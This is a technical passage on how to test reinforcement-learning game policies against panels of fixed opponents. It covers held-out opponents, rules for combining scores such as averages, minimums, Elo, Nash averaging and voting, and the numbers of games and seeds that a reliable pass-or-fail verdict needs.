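Scripted bots are not always this similar. In the Pokémon table, the columns for the highest-power and rules-of-thumb bots correlate at only 0.44, so names and descriptions are a poor guide to which anchors are duplicates.

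The choice of rows can mislead too. Hawili and colleagues also tried a replacement player that acted at random, which lowered the team's result by 13.0 points against TDM-Beta and 9.1 against feedforward IPPO. Adding that one row raises the correlation between those two columns from 0.40 to 0.80, because a random player does badly against almost any anchor. The tester should leave out hopeless policies before calculating correlations, so that the correlations show whether the anchors give similar results for policies near the pass mark.

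Even a very high correlation applies only to the kind of policy in the table. The team controlled by Qwen3.5-9B played ten games against each of the scripted bots. It drew four with TDM-Alpha (average margin −14.2) and three with TDM-Beta (−15.1), but lost all ten to TDM-Gamma (−20.5). Ten games per bot is a small sample, but the gap suggests that TDM-Gamma is much better at beating a passive opponent. If the panel had room for only two of the three bots, TDM-Gamma and either of the others would be a sensible choice.

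### Keeping some opponents held out

MARL-BattleGrounds uses all four anchors on its panel to choose the checkpoint that represents each run, so none of them is held out. The policies did not face TDM-Gamma or the long-trained MAPPO team in training, which makes these two better for selection than opponents from training. But the more checkpoints a run has, the more likely it is that one of them happens to suit these four anchors.

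Hawili and colleagues' later tournament is a cleaner test because each policy played on new maps against policies from the other five methods, which had no part in its training or selection. Recurrent IPPO still came first, but its margins were smaller against the trained teams (+0.6 to +7.0) than against the scripted bots (close to +8).

The harm from selecting on the wrong opponent is clearer in a fighting game. In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for Super Smash Bros. Melee, with 10 million and 75 million parameters. About every three hours, they tested the current policy against the game's built-in bot, an earlier checkpoint and MIMIC, an agent from another project. After the small policy's first run of reinforcement learning, they picked the checkpoint that earned the most reward against MIMIC. That checkpoint took about 0.9 more lives a minute from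 MIMIC than it lost.

They then tested that checkpoint in 34 games against each of three agents from another project, Slippi-AI. It won six games against Master, four against a specialist in one character, and none against Grandmaster. The checkpoint would still have passed any test that required only an advantage over MIMIC.

Janati and colleagues responded with a second run under different settings. They trained three versions and compared them in games against Master, Grandmaster, a weaker Slippi-AI agent called Diamond and another specialist. They then tested the version they chose on the final benchmark of 14 Slippi-AI agents. It won 240 of the 244 games in which both sides played the same character from the opponent's normal range.

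Master, Grandmaster and Diamond were among the 14, so the benchmark was not fully held out. Janati and colleagues acknowledge that the results against the selection opponents are not independent. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the total, though, since the small policy won 69 of 72 games against those three and 171 of 172 against the other 11. If we exclude from those 11 the specialist whose earlier result helped prompt the second run, the figure is still 159 of 160. However, the remaining agents come from the same project as the selection opponents, so they are not entirely unrelated to them.

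The safest arrangement is to use separate opponents for training, for choosing checkpoints and for the final test, and to take the final-test opponents from a different source. If the tester changes the training method after seeing the final scores, those opponents have been used for selection, and the next final test needs new ones.

### Held-out co-players in Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a test suite from Leibo and colleagues, applies the same idea to games in which players may cooperate as well as compete. Developers can train a policy in a given environment, with its map, objects and rules. The tester then places copies of the policy in that environment alongside agents from a "background population" that the policy has never encountered. Each pairing of an environment with a background population is called a scenario. The score is the average reward of the copies, excluding the background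 agents' reward.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public contest built on the suite. Twenty-three teams took part. In the final phase, each could submit up to three entries, which the organisers ran on 51 held-out scenarios, usually for 80 episodes each. They scaled the scores so that the best baseline in each environment scored 1 and the worst scored 0.

Tešić and colleagues examined whether the high scorers were better at cooperating. They labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required and used a statistical model to infer each entry's abilities from its pattern of scores. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at particular kinds of cooperation. According to the contest's organisers, the winner used hard-coded rules tailored to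 particular environments.

Holding out the co-players therefore did not guarantee a test of how well policies adapt to new ones. The environments were not new, and in some of them a policy could score highly while largely ignoring the other players. The evidence is indirect because the inferred abilities depend on the scenario labels, which Tešić and colleagues think need refining. But a tester can check for the problem by running a simple policy that ignores the other players. If that policy passes a scenario, another policy's pass there is weak evidence that it can adapt to new co-players.

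### Freezing the anchors

As with the Pgx checkpoints, an anchor's name is not enough to identify it. The developers of Slippi-AI gave Janati and colleagues a private agent that imitates different players depending on a setting. The larger Faynt policy won 33 of 34 games against it on the setting "Master Player" and 25 of 34 on the setting "Cody". With a pass mark of 80%, the policy would pass against "Master Player" and fail against "Cody", although the opponent's weights are the same.

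The record for each anchor should therefore include the exact weights or code, the version of the game and every setting that affects play, such as reaction delay, search time and whether the anchor picks its actions at random. As a check, Hawili and colleagues played their 7,200-game tournament twice with the same software, hardware and random seeds, and every game came out the same.

### How a panel goes wrong

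Map 45 is the clearest case of a broken bot, because the bots there would have lost to any policy that could find its way around. A bot may be broken if even poor policies do well against it on a particular map. Averages over all maps can hide this, so the tester should look at each combination of anchor and map. If a random player starts winning, that strongly suggests the anchor is at fault.

Some faults weaken a fixed opponent without stopping the game. The language-model player in VGC-Bench picks a random action whenever the model's reply isn't in the required format, so a formatting problem would look like bad play. Counting the unusable replies would reveal the problem. Hawili and colleagues did this for Qwen3.5-9B and found only 18 in 62,629, so formatting did not cause its heavy defeats.

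A policy may do better against a fixed opponent it trained against than against a new one that is equally hard for other policies to beat. The MARL-BattleGrounds scores show little sign of this. Recurrent IPPO beat TDM-Alpha and TDM-Beta, which it had met in training, by 7.7 and 8.0 points, and beat TDM-Gamma, which was new to it, by 7.6. But the three bots are so alike that training against two of them may have helped against the third. A comparison with an unrelated bot of similar strength would be more convincing.

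Highly correlated columns of results are one sign that the opponents are a family of similar bots. A shared handicap can also make every bot in the family easier to beat without showing up in the correlations. All 14 Slippi-AI agents in the Faynt benchmark act 21 or 24 frames late, which is at least a third of a second, while Faynt has no added delay. Janati and colleagues have not separately measured how much this difference contributed to their results.

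Both policies also played the private Slippi-AI agent, which has no added delay. The small policy won all 68 games, so its success doesn't depend entirely on slow opponents. But that agent may have been weaker in other ways, since the larger policy won 85% of its games against it and 61% against the 14 delayed agents. To measure the effect of the delay, a tester would need to use the same agent with and without it.

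As policies improve, an opponent that once separated them can become too weak to do so, because they all beat it in nearly 100% of games. Janati and colleagues also tested against seven specialists from Phillip, an older Melee project whose agents had competed with professional players. The larger policy won 234 of 238 games and the smaller won all 238. These results make the two look nearly equal, but against the 14 Slippi-AI agents the larger won 149 of 244 games and the smaller won 240. The Slippi-AI agents are now close to being too weak as well, since a policy better than the smaller one could win at most four more games.

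Leibo and colleagues expected this and planned to build new background populations from better agents as they appeared. MARL-BattleGrounds will renew its opponents through a monthly tournament starting in January 2027. A newcomer plays the nine current members and replaces the lowest-rated one if its own rating is higher. All entrants become public, so the members are not held-out opponents for later teams, which can train against them before entering.

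Renewing the panel also changes what a score means, because Elo ratings depend on which policies are in the pool. A tester who replaces an anchor should run some older policies against both the old panel and the new one before moving the pass mark. Otherwise, a drop in the pass rate could come from worse training or from a harder panel, and the tester couldn't tell which.

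## Turning several scores into one verdict

After choosing and freezing the panel, the tester has to combine each run's scores into a pass or a fail. Below, s_ij is the score of policy i against anchor j, n is the number of anchors and t is the pass mark. Three invented policies, with win rates in per cent against five anchors, show how much the verdict depends on the rule for combining scores.

| Policy | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Anchor 4 | Anchor 5 | Average | Lowest |
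|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 58 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 56 |
| Uneven | 75 | 72 | 70 | 66 | 42 | 65 | 42 |
| Specialist | 95 | 90 | 71 | 59 | 20 | 67 | 20 |

### Averages, minimums and quotas

The simplest rule passes a policy if its average over the anchors is high enough:

(1/n) Σ_j s_ij ≥ t.

With a pass mark of 60, Uneven and Specialist pass and Steady fails. Averaging gives all anchors equal weight and lets a good result against one make up for a bad result against another. It favours policies that beat weak opponents by a wide margin. A duplicate anchor counts twice, so adding a second copy of anchor 5 lowers Specialist's average from 67 to 59 and makes it fail, although the tester has learned nothing new about the policy.

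A weighted average lets some anchors count for more than others. The policy passes if Σ_j w_j s_ij ≥ t, where the weights add up to 1. If each weight is the share of games the policy will play against that kind of opponent, the average is the score to expect in use, provided the opponents don't adapt. Weights can also correct for duplicates. In the MARL-BattleGrounds panel, giving one-sixth to each of the three similar scripted bots and one-half to the trained team would make the bots count as one opponent. The tester should fix the weights before seeing any scores, because the choice can decide the verdict. With a threshold of 60, Specialist passes if anchor 5 has a weight of 30% and the others share the rest equally, but fails if anchor 5 has 35%.

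The minimum rule looks only at the worst result:

min_j s_ij ≥ t.

Setting a pass mark t for a policy's lowest score is the same as requiring at least t against every anchor. Using a separate mark t_j for each anchor allows for differences in difficulty, which the Big 2 results showed was needed. With a single mark of 40, Steady and Uneven pass and Specialist fails. With a mark of 55, only Steady passes. Under this rule, no other score can make up for one bad match-up, so it favours policies with no weak spot, even if they never win by much. Adding an exact copy of an anchor leaves the true minimum unchanged, but with a limited number of games it gives the policy one more chance to fail through bad luck. The main danger is that the verdict depends on a single score, so one broken or irrelevant anchor can fail every run.

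A quota is a more forgiving rule that passes a policy if it reaches the mark against at least k anchors, such as four of the five. With a mark of 55, all three policies pass. A quota makes sense if the tester suspects that one anchor is unrepresentative but doesn't know which. But the size of a failure doesn't matter, so Specialist's 20% and Uneven's 42% each count as one miss. Adding a second copy of anchor 5 also forces the tester to change "four of five" to either "four of six", which all three policies still pass, or "five of six", which only Steady passes.

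### Average and worst case in repeated rock-paper-scissors

For the benchmark with 43 competition programs, or bots, and 1,000-round matches, Lanctot and colleagues report both an average and a worst case. An agent's population return is its average score per match against a bot drawn at random from the 43. Its within-population exploitability is its within-panel exploitability with the 43 bots as the panel. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, this is the lowest score in the agent's row with the sign reversed. They rank agents by an aggregate score, the return minus the exploitability, which equals the average plus the minimum.

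The table lists the ten best bots by that score, followed by the best learned agent of each type. The two pass marks, a return of at least 150 and an exploitability of at most 50, are chosen here for illustration.

| Agent | Return | Exploitability | Aggregate, as printed | Return ≥ 150 | Both marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 | Pass | Pass |
| Iocainebot | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 | Pass | Pass |
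| Biopic | 196.36 | 36.66 | 159.70 | Pass | Pass |
| Boom | 169.11 | 27.93 | 141.19 | Pass | Pass |
| Shofar | 152.01 | 16.87 | 135.14 | Pass | Pass |
| Robertot | 177.77 | 50.16 | 127.61 | Pass | Fail |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 | Pass | Fail |
| Mod1bot | 203.16 | 90.16 | 113.00 | Pass | Fail |
| Sweetrock | 146.25 | 41.21 | 105.04 | Fail | Fail |
| Piedra | 146.08 | 41.44 | 104.64 | Fail | Fail |
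| PopRL | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 | Pass | Pass |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 | Pass | Pass |
| Regret minimiser | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 | Pass | Pass |
| Q-learning, recall 10 | −0.52 | 8.62 | 8.10 | Fail | Fail |
| R-NaD | −10 to 5 | 20 to 40 | −50 to −25 | Fail | Fail |

Eight of the ten bots pass on return alone, and five of those also pass on exploitability. Phasenbott has the third-highest return, but it loses 112 points a match to another bot. Robertot fails by 0.16 points, and losing a single round lowers a match score by a whole point, so its failure means little.

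A single pass mark on the aggregate would give different results. An agent that exactly met both pass marks would have an aggregate of 100, and all ten bots score higher. Sweetrock and Piedra would pass because their low exploitability makes up for a low return, and Phasenbott would pass because its high return makes up for high exploitability.

The exploitability mark changes no verdict among the five learned agents, partly because the table shows the best agent of each type by aggregate score, which already penalises exploitability. The mark does change verdicts in the fuller results. Lanctot and colleagues tested 16 versions of the regret minimiser, a method that tracks how much better it would have done by playing differently. Twelve reach a return of 150, but only five of those also meet the exploitability mark. Among all 43 bots, 11 pass on return and five pass on both.

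The printed aggregate for Q-learning, 8.10, doesn't match its two components. A return of −0.52 minus an exploitability of 8.62 is −9.14. Adding the two numbers gives exactly 8.10, so the most likely explanation is a sign error. With a pass mark of 0 on the aggregate, the agent passes on the printed figure and fails on the recalculated one, though it fails the pass mark for return either way.

Chinchilla, a family of language models, shows how differently the simple rules can treat the same results. The model reads the moves so far and predicts the opponent's next move, and the agent plays whatever beats it. These are the results for three sizes of the model, measured by the number of parameters:

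| Model size | Average score | Bots beaten, of 43 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 177.2 | 30 | −174.7 |
| 7 billion | 198.6 | 29 | −165.4 |
| 70 billion | 201.0 | 28 | −45.8 |

The two larger models are almost level on average, and a quota of 29 bots would pass both smaller models and fail the largest. Several of the wins and losses are by only a few points, so the ranking by bots beaten could be luck. The largest model's worst result is far better than the others'. A quota doesn't reflect that improvement, because the model still loses to the strongest bots, though by much less.

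The averages also depend heavily on a few very weak opponents. The 70-billion model wins more than 840 points a match from each of six bots, including one that always plays rock. Those six account for about two-thirds of its total, and it averages only 79 against the other 37. Adding a second copy of the always-rock bot would raise its population return from 201 to 219 but would not change its worst score.

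### How much the 43 bots miss

A bot's low within-population exploitability may only mean that the panel lacks an opponent that can exploit it. To check this, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight new opponents against each bot, using two learning methods with four lengths of memory, and recorded the most that any of the eight won. Averaged over the 43 bots, the best new opponent for each bot won 420.3 points a match, while the best opponent already on the panel won 316.1, or 75.2% as much. For most bots, this percentage was between 50% and 100%.

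That is good enough to separate Greenberg from Phasenbott but not to decide the closer cases. If the panel wins only half of what a trained opponent could win from Biopic and Boom, their true figures are at least 73 and 56, and both fail because they are above the mark of 50. Shofar would still pass at 34.

The return has a similar problem when an agent has trained on the panel. PopRL trained against all 43 bots and a second learning agent, so its return of 258 is not a held-out result. Lanctot and colleagues measured the effect with IMPALA, the learning method PopRL builds on. IMPALA reached a return of 220 when trained and tested on the whole panel. When trained on 33 bots and tested on the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130 over 50 different splits. With a pass mark of 150, it would pass the first test but fail the second.

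### Why a single rating can't represent a cycle

Elo ratings replace a policy's row of scores with one number. The predicted probability that policy i beats policy j is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)),

where r_i and r_j are their ratings. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve on a different scale, with probability e^(ρ_i) / (e^(ρ_i) + e^(ρ_j)). A computer adjusts the ratings until the predictions fit the results as closely as possible.

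Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that once the ratings are fitted, each player's predicted win rates against the others add up to the same total as its actual win rates. The rating therefore reflects only that total. If every policy plays every anchor equally often, a higher average win rate always means a higher rating, so a pass mark on the rating is equivalent to one on the average. Ratings are more useful when policies have played different opponents, because a win against a highly rated opponent then counts for more.

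This scheme fails when results form a cycle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, then A must be rated above B, B above C, and C above A, which no three numbers can satisfy.

The problem occurs in Go. Balduzzi and colleagues examined the older program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network (which judges positions) and the other its policy network (which suggests moves).

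| Match-up | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups. The extended version gives each player two more numbers, a and b, and adds a_i b_j − b_i a_j to the difference in ratings before converting it to a probability. This version predicts all three favourites correctly. However, the policies no longer lie on one scale, so a tester who wants a pass mark must again specify which opponents it applies to.

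Duplicates can distort Elo even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C in only 63% of games. Most of the results now involve B and are close to even, so the fitted ratings of A and C are close together too.

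One answer is to publish the full table next to the rating. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained policies for a simulated badminton game and played saved checkpoints against a fixed pool of 30 earlier and later ones, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but some policies did well against recent opponents and badly against an older style. A single average would hide that difference. Ding uses Bradley–Terry ratings only to summarise the results afterwards, which they do well. Across five seeds, the ratings of policies that trained mostly against recent checkpoints stopped rising at about 3 million steps. When policies trained against a wider range of opponents from that point on, their ratings kept rising until 5 or 6 million.

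### AlphaStar's ratings and its worst results

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) compared ratings with worst results for AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II trained in a "league" of current and past policies. The researchers tested four ways of choosing its training opponents, in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races. They calculated each policy's Elo rating from games against a fixed set of test agents. They also measured its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over the training run.

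| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half current self, half past versions weighted towards the hardest | 1540 | 71% |
| Current self only | 1519 | 46% |
| Past versions, weighted towards the hardest | 1273 | 70% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |

The first two rows are only 21 rating points apart, so on AlphaStar's scale the first method would win about 52% of games against the second. But the policy trained by plain self-play, which faces only its current self, typically lost more than half its games against at least one of its past versions. If the pass mark is a rating of 1500, only the first two methods pass. If it is a lowest win rate of 60%, all but plain self-play pass. Only the mixed method passes both. The results may differ partly because the two columns use different opponents.

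Vinyals and colleagues argue that training for a high average can produce policies that are easy to exploit, because a strong but rare counter-strategy has little effect on an average over many opponents. They also used the strict rule, which sets a threshold for every opponent. Agents trained to find weaknesses in the whole league could join it early only if they beat every member in more than 70% of games.

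How misleading a rating is depends on which policies are in the pool. In AlphaStar's full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one agent trained to exploit others, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. A rating therefore summarizes the main agents fairly well but the exploiters poorly.

### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, calculates the anchor weights from the scores themselves. Imagine a game between two players. One picks a policy and wants a high score, while the other picks an anchor and wants a low one, and both may randomise. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing their mix. The anchor player's mix, q, then supplies the weights, and a policy passes if

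Σ_j q_j s_ij ≥ t.

If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

For the three invented policies, the equilibrium puts 52% of the weight on anchor 3, 48% on anchor 5 and none on the other three. Steady and Uneven tie at 56.5 and Specialist gets 46.4, so with a pass mark of 50 only Specialist fails. The method favours policies that score well against the hardest combination of anchors. Adding a second copy of anchor 5 would not change any score, because the two copies would share the 48%. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore suggest including every available opponent, since duplicates and easy opponents do no harm.

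The method has a serious flaw for pass-fail testing, though, because its weights depend on which policies are in the table. If the tester leaves out Uneven, the weight on anchor 3 rises to 71% and Specialist's score rises from 46.4 to 56.3, so Specialist passes even though none of its own results has changed.

The same instability appears in real data. In their study of voting, Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 Atari video games. The equilibrium used only four of the games and ended in a four-way tie for first place. When they added the scores of a human and a random player, the new equilibrium also used four games, but only one was from the original four. The method also needs scores in comparable units. On the raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to a skiing game, because its scores are large negative numbers.

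Small changes in the data can also have large effects. Balduzzi and colleagues construct an example with three players in which a tiny change in the results drops one player from level with the rest to the equivalent of an 18% win rate. They also acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to weight the opponents differently. In games with more than two players, the method may even lose its protection against duplicates. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes an extension of Nash averaging to such games that does not guarantee this protection.

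### Voting

Voting methods use only the order of the policies. They treat each anchor as a voter, rank the policies by their scores against it, and combine the rankings with a voting rule. Lanctot and colleagues recommend this approach partly because it works when the scores have different units, such as goals in one game and win rates in another.

In the invented table, Specialist ranks first, Uneven second and Steady third against anchors 1, 2 and 3. Against anchor 4, Uneven ranks first, Specialist second and Steady third. Against anchor 5, Steady ranks first, Uneven second and Specialist third. Under plurality voting, which counts first places, Specialist wins with three of the five. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for first place and one for second, Specialist wins with 7 points to Uneven's 6 and Steady's 2. Specialist is also the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats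 each of the others in a head-to-head vote. With each anchor counted as one vote, it beats Uneven by 3 to 2 and Steady by 4 to 1.

Specialist's lead over Uneven depends on anchor 3, where it scores 71 to Uneven's 70. That one-point difference counts as much as Uneven's 22-point lead over Specialist against anchor 5. Voting therefore favours policies that are slightly better against many anchors over policies that avoid heavy defeats.

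Duplicating an anchor gives it an extra vote. With two copies of anchor 5, Specialist and Uneven tie at 3 votes each, and with three copies Uneven wins. Voting rules described as "clone-proof" don't prevent this, because they protect only against copies of the candidates, which here are the policies. That protection is useful when a developer enters twenty nearly identical checkpoints. Lanctot and colleagues deliberately don't require the same protection against duplicate tasks, because it would stop testers from giving an important task more weight by repeating it.

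Votes can also form cycles. In the first rock-paper-scissors table, where the anchors always play one move, two of the three anchors rank paper-heavy above rock-heavy, two rank scissors-heavy above paper-heavy, and two rank rock-heavy above scissors-heavy, so there is no Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries is a voting method that gives each policy a probability instead of picking a single winner. It treats the vote margins between pairs of policies as the payoffs of a game, and the game's equilibrium gives the probabilities. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1. The three policies in this cycle get one-third each, which means the panel can't put them in order.

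A tester might want a voting rule to rank any Condorcet winner first, and also to make a policy the winner on the whole panel if it wins on each half. Lanctot and colleagues cite a proof that no rule without randomness can guarantee both, though maximal lotteries do. In practice the rules often agree. All nine that they tried ranked the same Atari agent, Rainbow, first. The rules agreed less in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, where the test was to predict the order in which human players would finish. The Copeland rule and approval voting made significantly fewer errors than Elo, and the Borda count made significantly more.

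Voting ranks the policies but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. The tester can solve this by adding a reference policy that is just good enough and passing every policy that scores higher than it against a majority of the anchors. Each verdict then depends only on the scores of that policy and the reference, so adding or removing other runs doesn't change it.

### Average or worst case

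The choice between an average and a minimum depends mainly on whether opponents can choose how to play against the policy. If they can't, the average is the better guide. A card-playing program on a public server mostly meets people who have never played it before, so a strategy that beats it will barely lower its win rate if only one player in a thousand uses it. AlphaStar's official rating, above 99.8% of ranked human players, is a similar kind of result, since it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues note that such games don't directly measure how far opponents could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

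If opponents can choose their strategy, an attacker who finds a weakness can use it every time, so it doesn't matter how often each fixed opponent appears on the panel. The Hierarchical PPO defender from the second CAGE challenge lost about 38 points a game on average over the two attackers, but it would lose 58 in every game against an attacker free to pick the better strategy. Whether a network defender passes should therefore depend on its worst result.

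The minimum score is a poor test on its own. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the Q-learning agent passes an exploitability threshold of 50 even though, like the uniform policy, it scores about zero against a panel full of beatable opponents. A tester who wants both a good average and a good worst result needs a separate threshold for each, as in the test that only five of the 43 bots passed. With separate thresholds, a large win over the bot that always plays rock can't make up for a heavy loss to Phasenbott.

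## How many games and training runs a verdict needs

The rules for combining scores treat every score in the table as exact, but each is an estimate from a limited number of games, and luck in those games can change the verdict. The seed and the choice of a run's best-scoring checkpoint also add error. Playing more games reduces only the error from luck in those games. To learn how much the seed matters, a tester needs more training runs. To remove the luck from a chosen checkpoint's score, the tester needs to play new games after choosing it.

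### Chance in the games

If a policy wins a share p̂ of n independent games, the standard error of that share is

√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

In about 95% of tests, a policy's score falls within 1.96 standard errors of its true win rate. For a policy that wins half of 100 games, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so this margin is about 10 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

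The simplest 95% interval, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are few games or the score is near 0 or 1. A policy that wins 20 games out of 20 gets a standard error of 0, so its interval contains only 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated language model tests with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested the same intervals on agents that operate phone apps. With three attempts per task, the intervals contained the true rate only 25% of the time, because most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1.

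Both papers recommend the Wilson interval, which runs between

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 55 wins in 100 games, it runs from 45% to 64%, so the policy could easily be worse than its opponent. For 20 wins out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes a shortcut that gives similar results: add two wins and two losses to the record, then use the simple formula.

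A tester can also work out the number of games in advance. To tell a true win rate p₁ from a reference rate p₀, with a 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of games is about

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

| True win rate | Games needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

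These numbers apply to testing one policy against a fixed pass mark. Distinguishing a policy that wins 55% of its games against an anchor from one that wins 50% takes almost 1,600 games per policy, because both scores are uncertain.

The formulas assume that the games are independent. Two players that never randomise will repeat the same game from the same starting position, so a thousand of those games contain no more information than one. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a Connect Four player built on a language model. Policy learned only from the results of games, while Hybrid also received rewards for individual moves. Policy won 75 of 180 games and Hybrid won 65, but the ten games that made the difference all followed the same sequence of moves, so they were in effect a single result.

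### What more anchors do to the errors

Suppose a sound policy has a 5% chance of failing against each anchor through bad luck. If it must pass against all m anchors, its chance of failing overall is 1 − 0.95^m. Its lowest score also falls as anchors are added, even if it is equally good against all of them. The last column below assumes a true win rate of 60% against every anchor and 100 games against each.

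| Anchors | Chance that a sound policy fails | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 57% |
| 4 | 19% | 55% |
| 10 | 40% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 51% |

The size of the problem depends on the rule for combining scores. An average becomes more precise as anchors are added because it uses all the games. In this example, its standard error falls from 4.9 points with one anchor to 1.5 with ten. A quota also helps, since a sound policy that has to pass only four of five anchors fails 2% of the time, compared with 23% if it has to pass all five.

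A tester who needs the strict rule can play more games per anchor. Suppose the pass mark is 55% and the policy truly wins 60% of games against each of ten anchors. With 100 games per anchor, the policy has a 75% chance of scoring below the mark against at least one. That chance drops to 17% with 400 games and to below 1% with 1,000.

If playing more games is impractical, the tester can lower the pass threshold to allow for the number of anchors. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so a 5% overall risk of failing a good policy across ten anchors leaves 0.5% for each. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests corrections of this kind for studies that make many comparisons. With 100 games per anchor and a true win rate of 60%, the threshold falls from 52% for a single anchor to 47% for ten. However, a lower threshold lets more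 bad policies through. A policy with a true win rate of 45% against one of the anchors has a 10% chance of reaching 52% against it and a 38% chance of reaching 47%.

Another remedy is to play new games against the anchor with the lowest score and judge that pairing on the new games alone. In the ten-anchor example, the lowest score averages 52.5%, but the same pairing would average 60% in the second test. If a policy fails only when it scores below the pass mark against the same anchor twice, a sound policy's risk of failing drops from 40% to about 2.5%. The second test also gives an unsound policy another chance to pass. A policy with a 90% chance of failing each test has an 81% chance of failing both, so the second test should be larger than the first.

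The tester can also allow a third verdict, "undecided". The policy passes if the whole interval lies above the pass mark, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is otherwise undecided. With a 50% pass mark, 100 games and a Wilson interval, the policy passes with 60 or more wins and fails with 40 or fewer. With 780 games, only scores between about 46.5% and 53.5% are undecided. The tester should decide in advance how many more games an undecided policy will play. Stopping as soon as the score looks good would favour lucky policies, unless the tester uses a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks.

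### Choosing the best checkpoint

The highest of many scores overestimates the true win rate for the same reason that the lowest underestimates it. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true win rate of 50%, and each plays 100 games. The best score will average about 59%. If the pass mark is 55%, there is a 98% chance that at least one checkpoint reaches it. If the best-scoring checkpoint then played 100 new games, it would have an 18% chance of reaching the pass mark again.

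Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a language model trained to answer questions with a search tool. In tests of about 36 questions each, one checkpoint scored 66.7% on one set of questions and 41.7% on another. With 500 questions each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and the margins that had guided the choice of checkpoint disappeared.

Selection can also reverse a comparison between methods. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that most papers on a set of Atari games averaged the results at the end of training, but the paper on a method called CURL used a procedure that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues applied that procedure to an older method, DER, it scored far above CURL's published result.

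The size of the bias depends on how much the checkpoints' scores vary. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports this variation over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. Within a typical run, the standard deviation was at most 0.6 points of reward for the paper's own method and between 5.1 and 21.0 points for methods based on neural networks. Some of that variation may be real change in the policy, in which case picking a good checkpoint is worthwhile, but the score used to pick it is still a biased estimate of the checkpoint's quality.

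Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new games, as in MARL-BattleGrounds, removes from its score any luck that may have helped it get chosen, but not any advantage it has against those particular opponents.

### A failed run and a failed method

A developer who wants to release one particular policy can find out whether it is good enough by playing more games with it, regardless of the seed used to train it. A developer who plans to use the training method again needs to know how often it produces a bad policy, which requires testing policies from several training runs, however many games each one plays.

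Two of the ten runs of *Territory Paint Wars* fell short of a 60% pass mark. Even if both verdicts are correct, the Wilson interval for the method's failure rate runs from about 6% to 51%. If none of the ten runs had failed, the upper limit would still be 28%. Getting that limit below 10% takes 35 runs without a failure. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the same calculation with 50 seeds. When all 50 runs succeed, the interval for a new run's chance of success is 92.9% to 100%.

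Comparing two methods by their average scores also takes many seeds. Verma gives the number for each method as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of scores between seeds. In Verma's experiments σ was about 5 percentage points, so a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference almost 100. Self-play runs can vary more. The ten *Territory Paint Wars* runs covered a range of 38 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 12. At that level, even a 10-point difference takes about 23 seeds per method.

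Verma warns against putting the wrong standard deviation into this formula. The variation between checkpoints of one run, or between repeated tests of one policy, is often easier to measure, but neither measures how results would change with a new seed.

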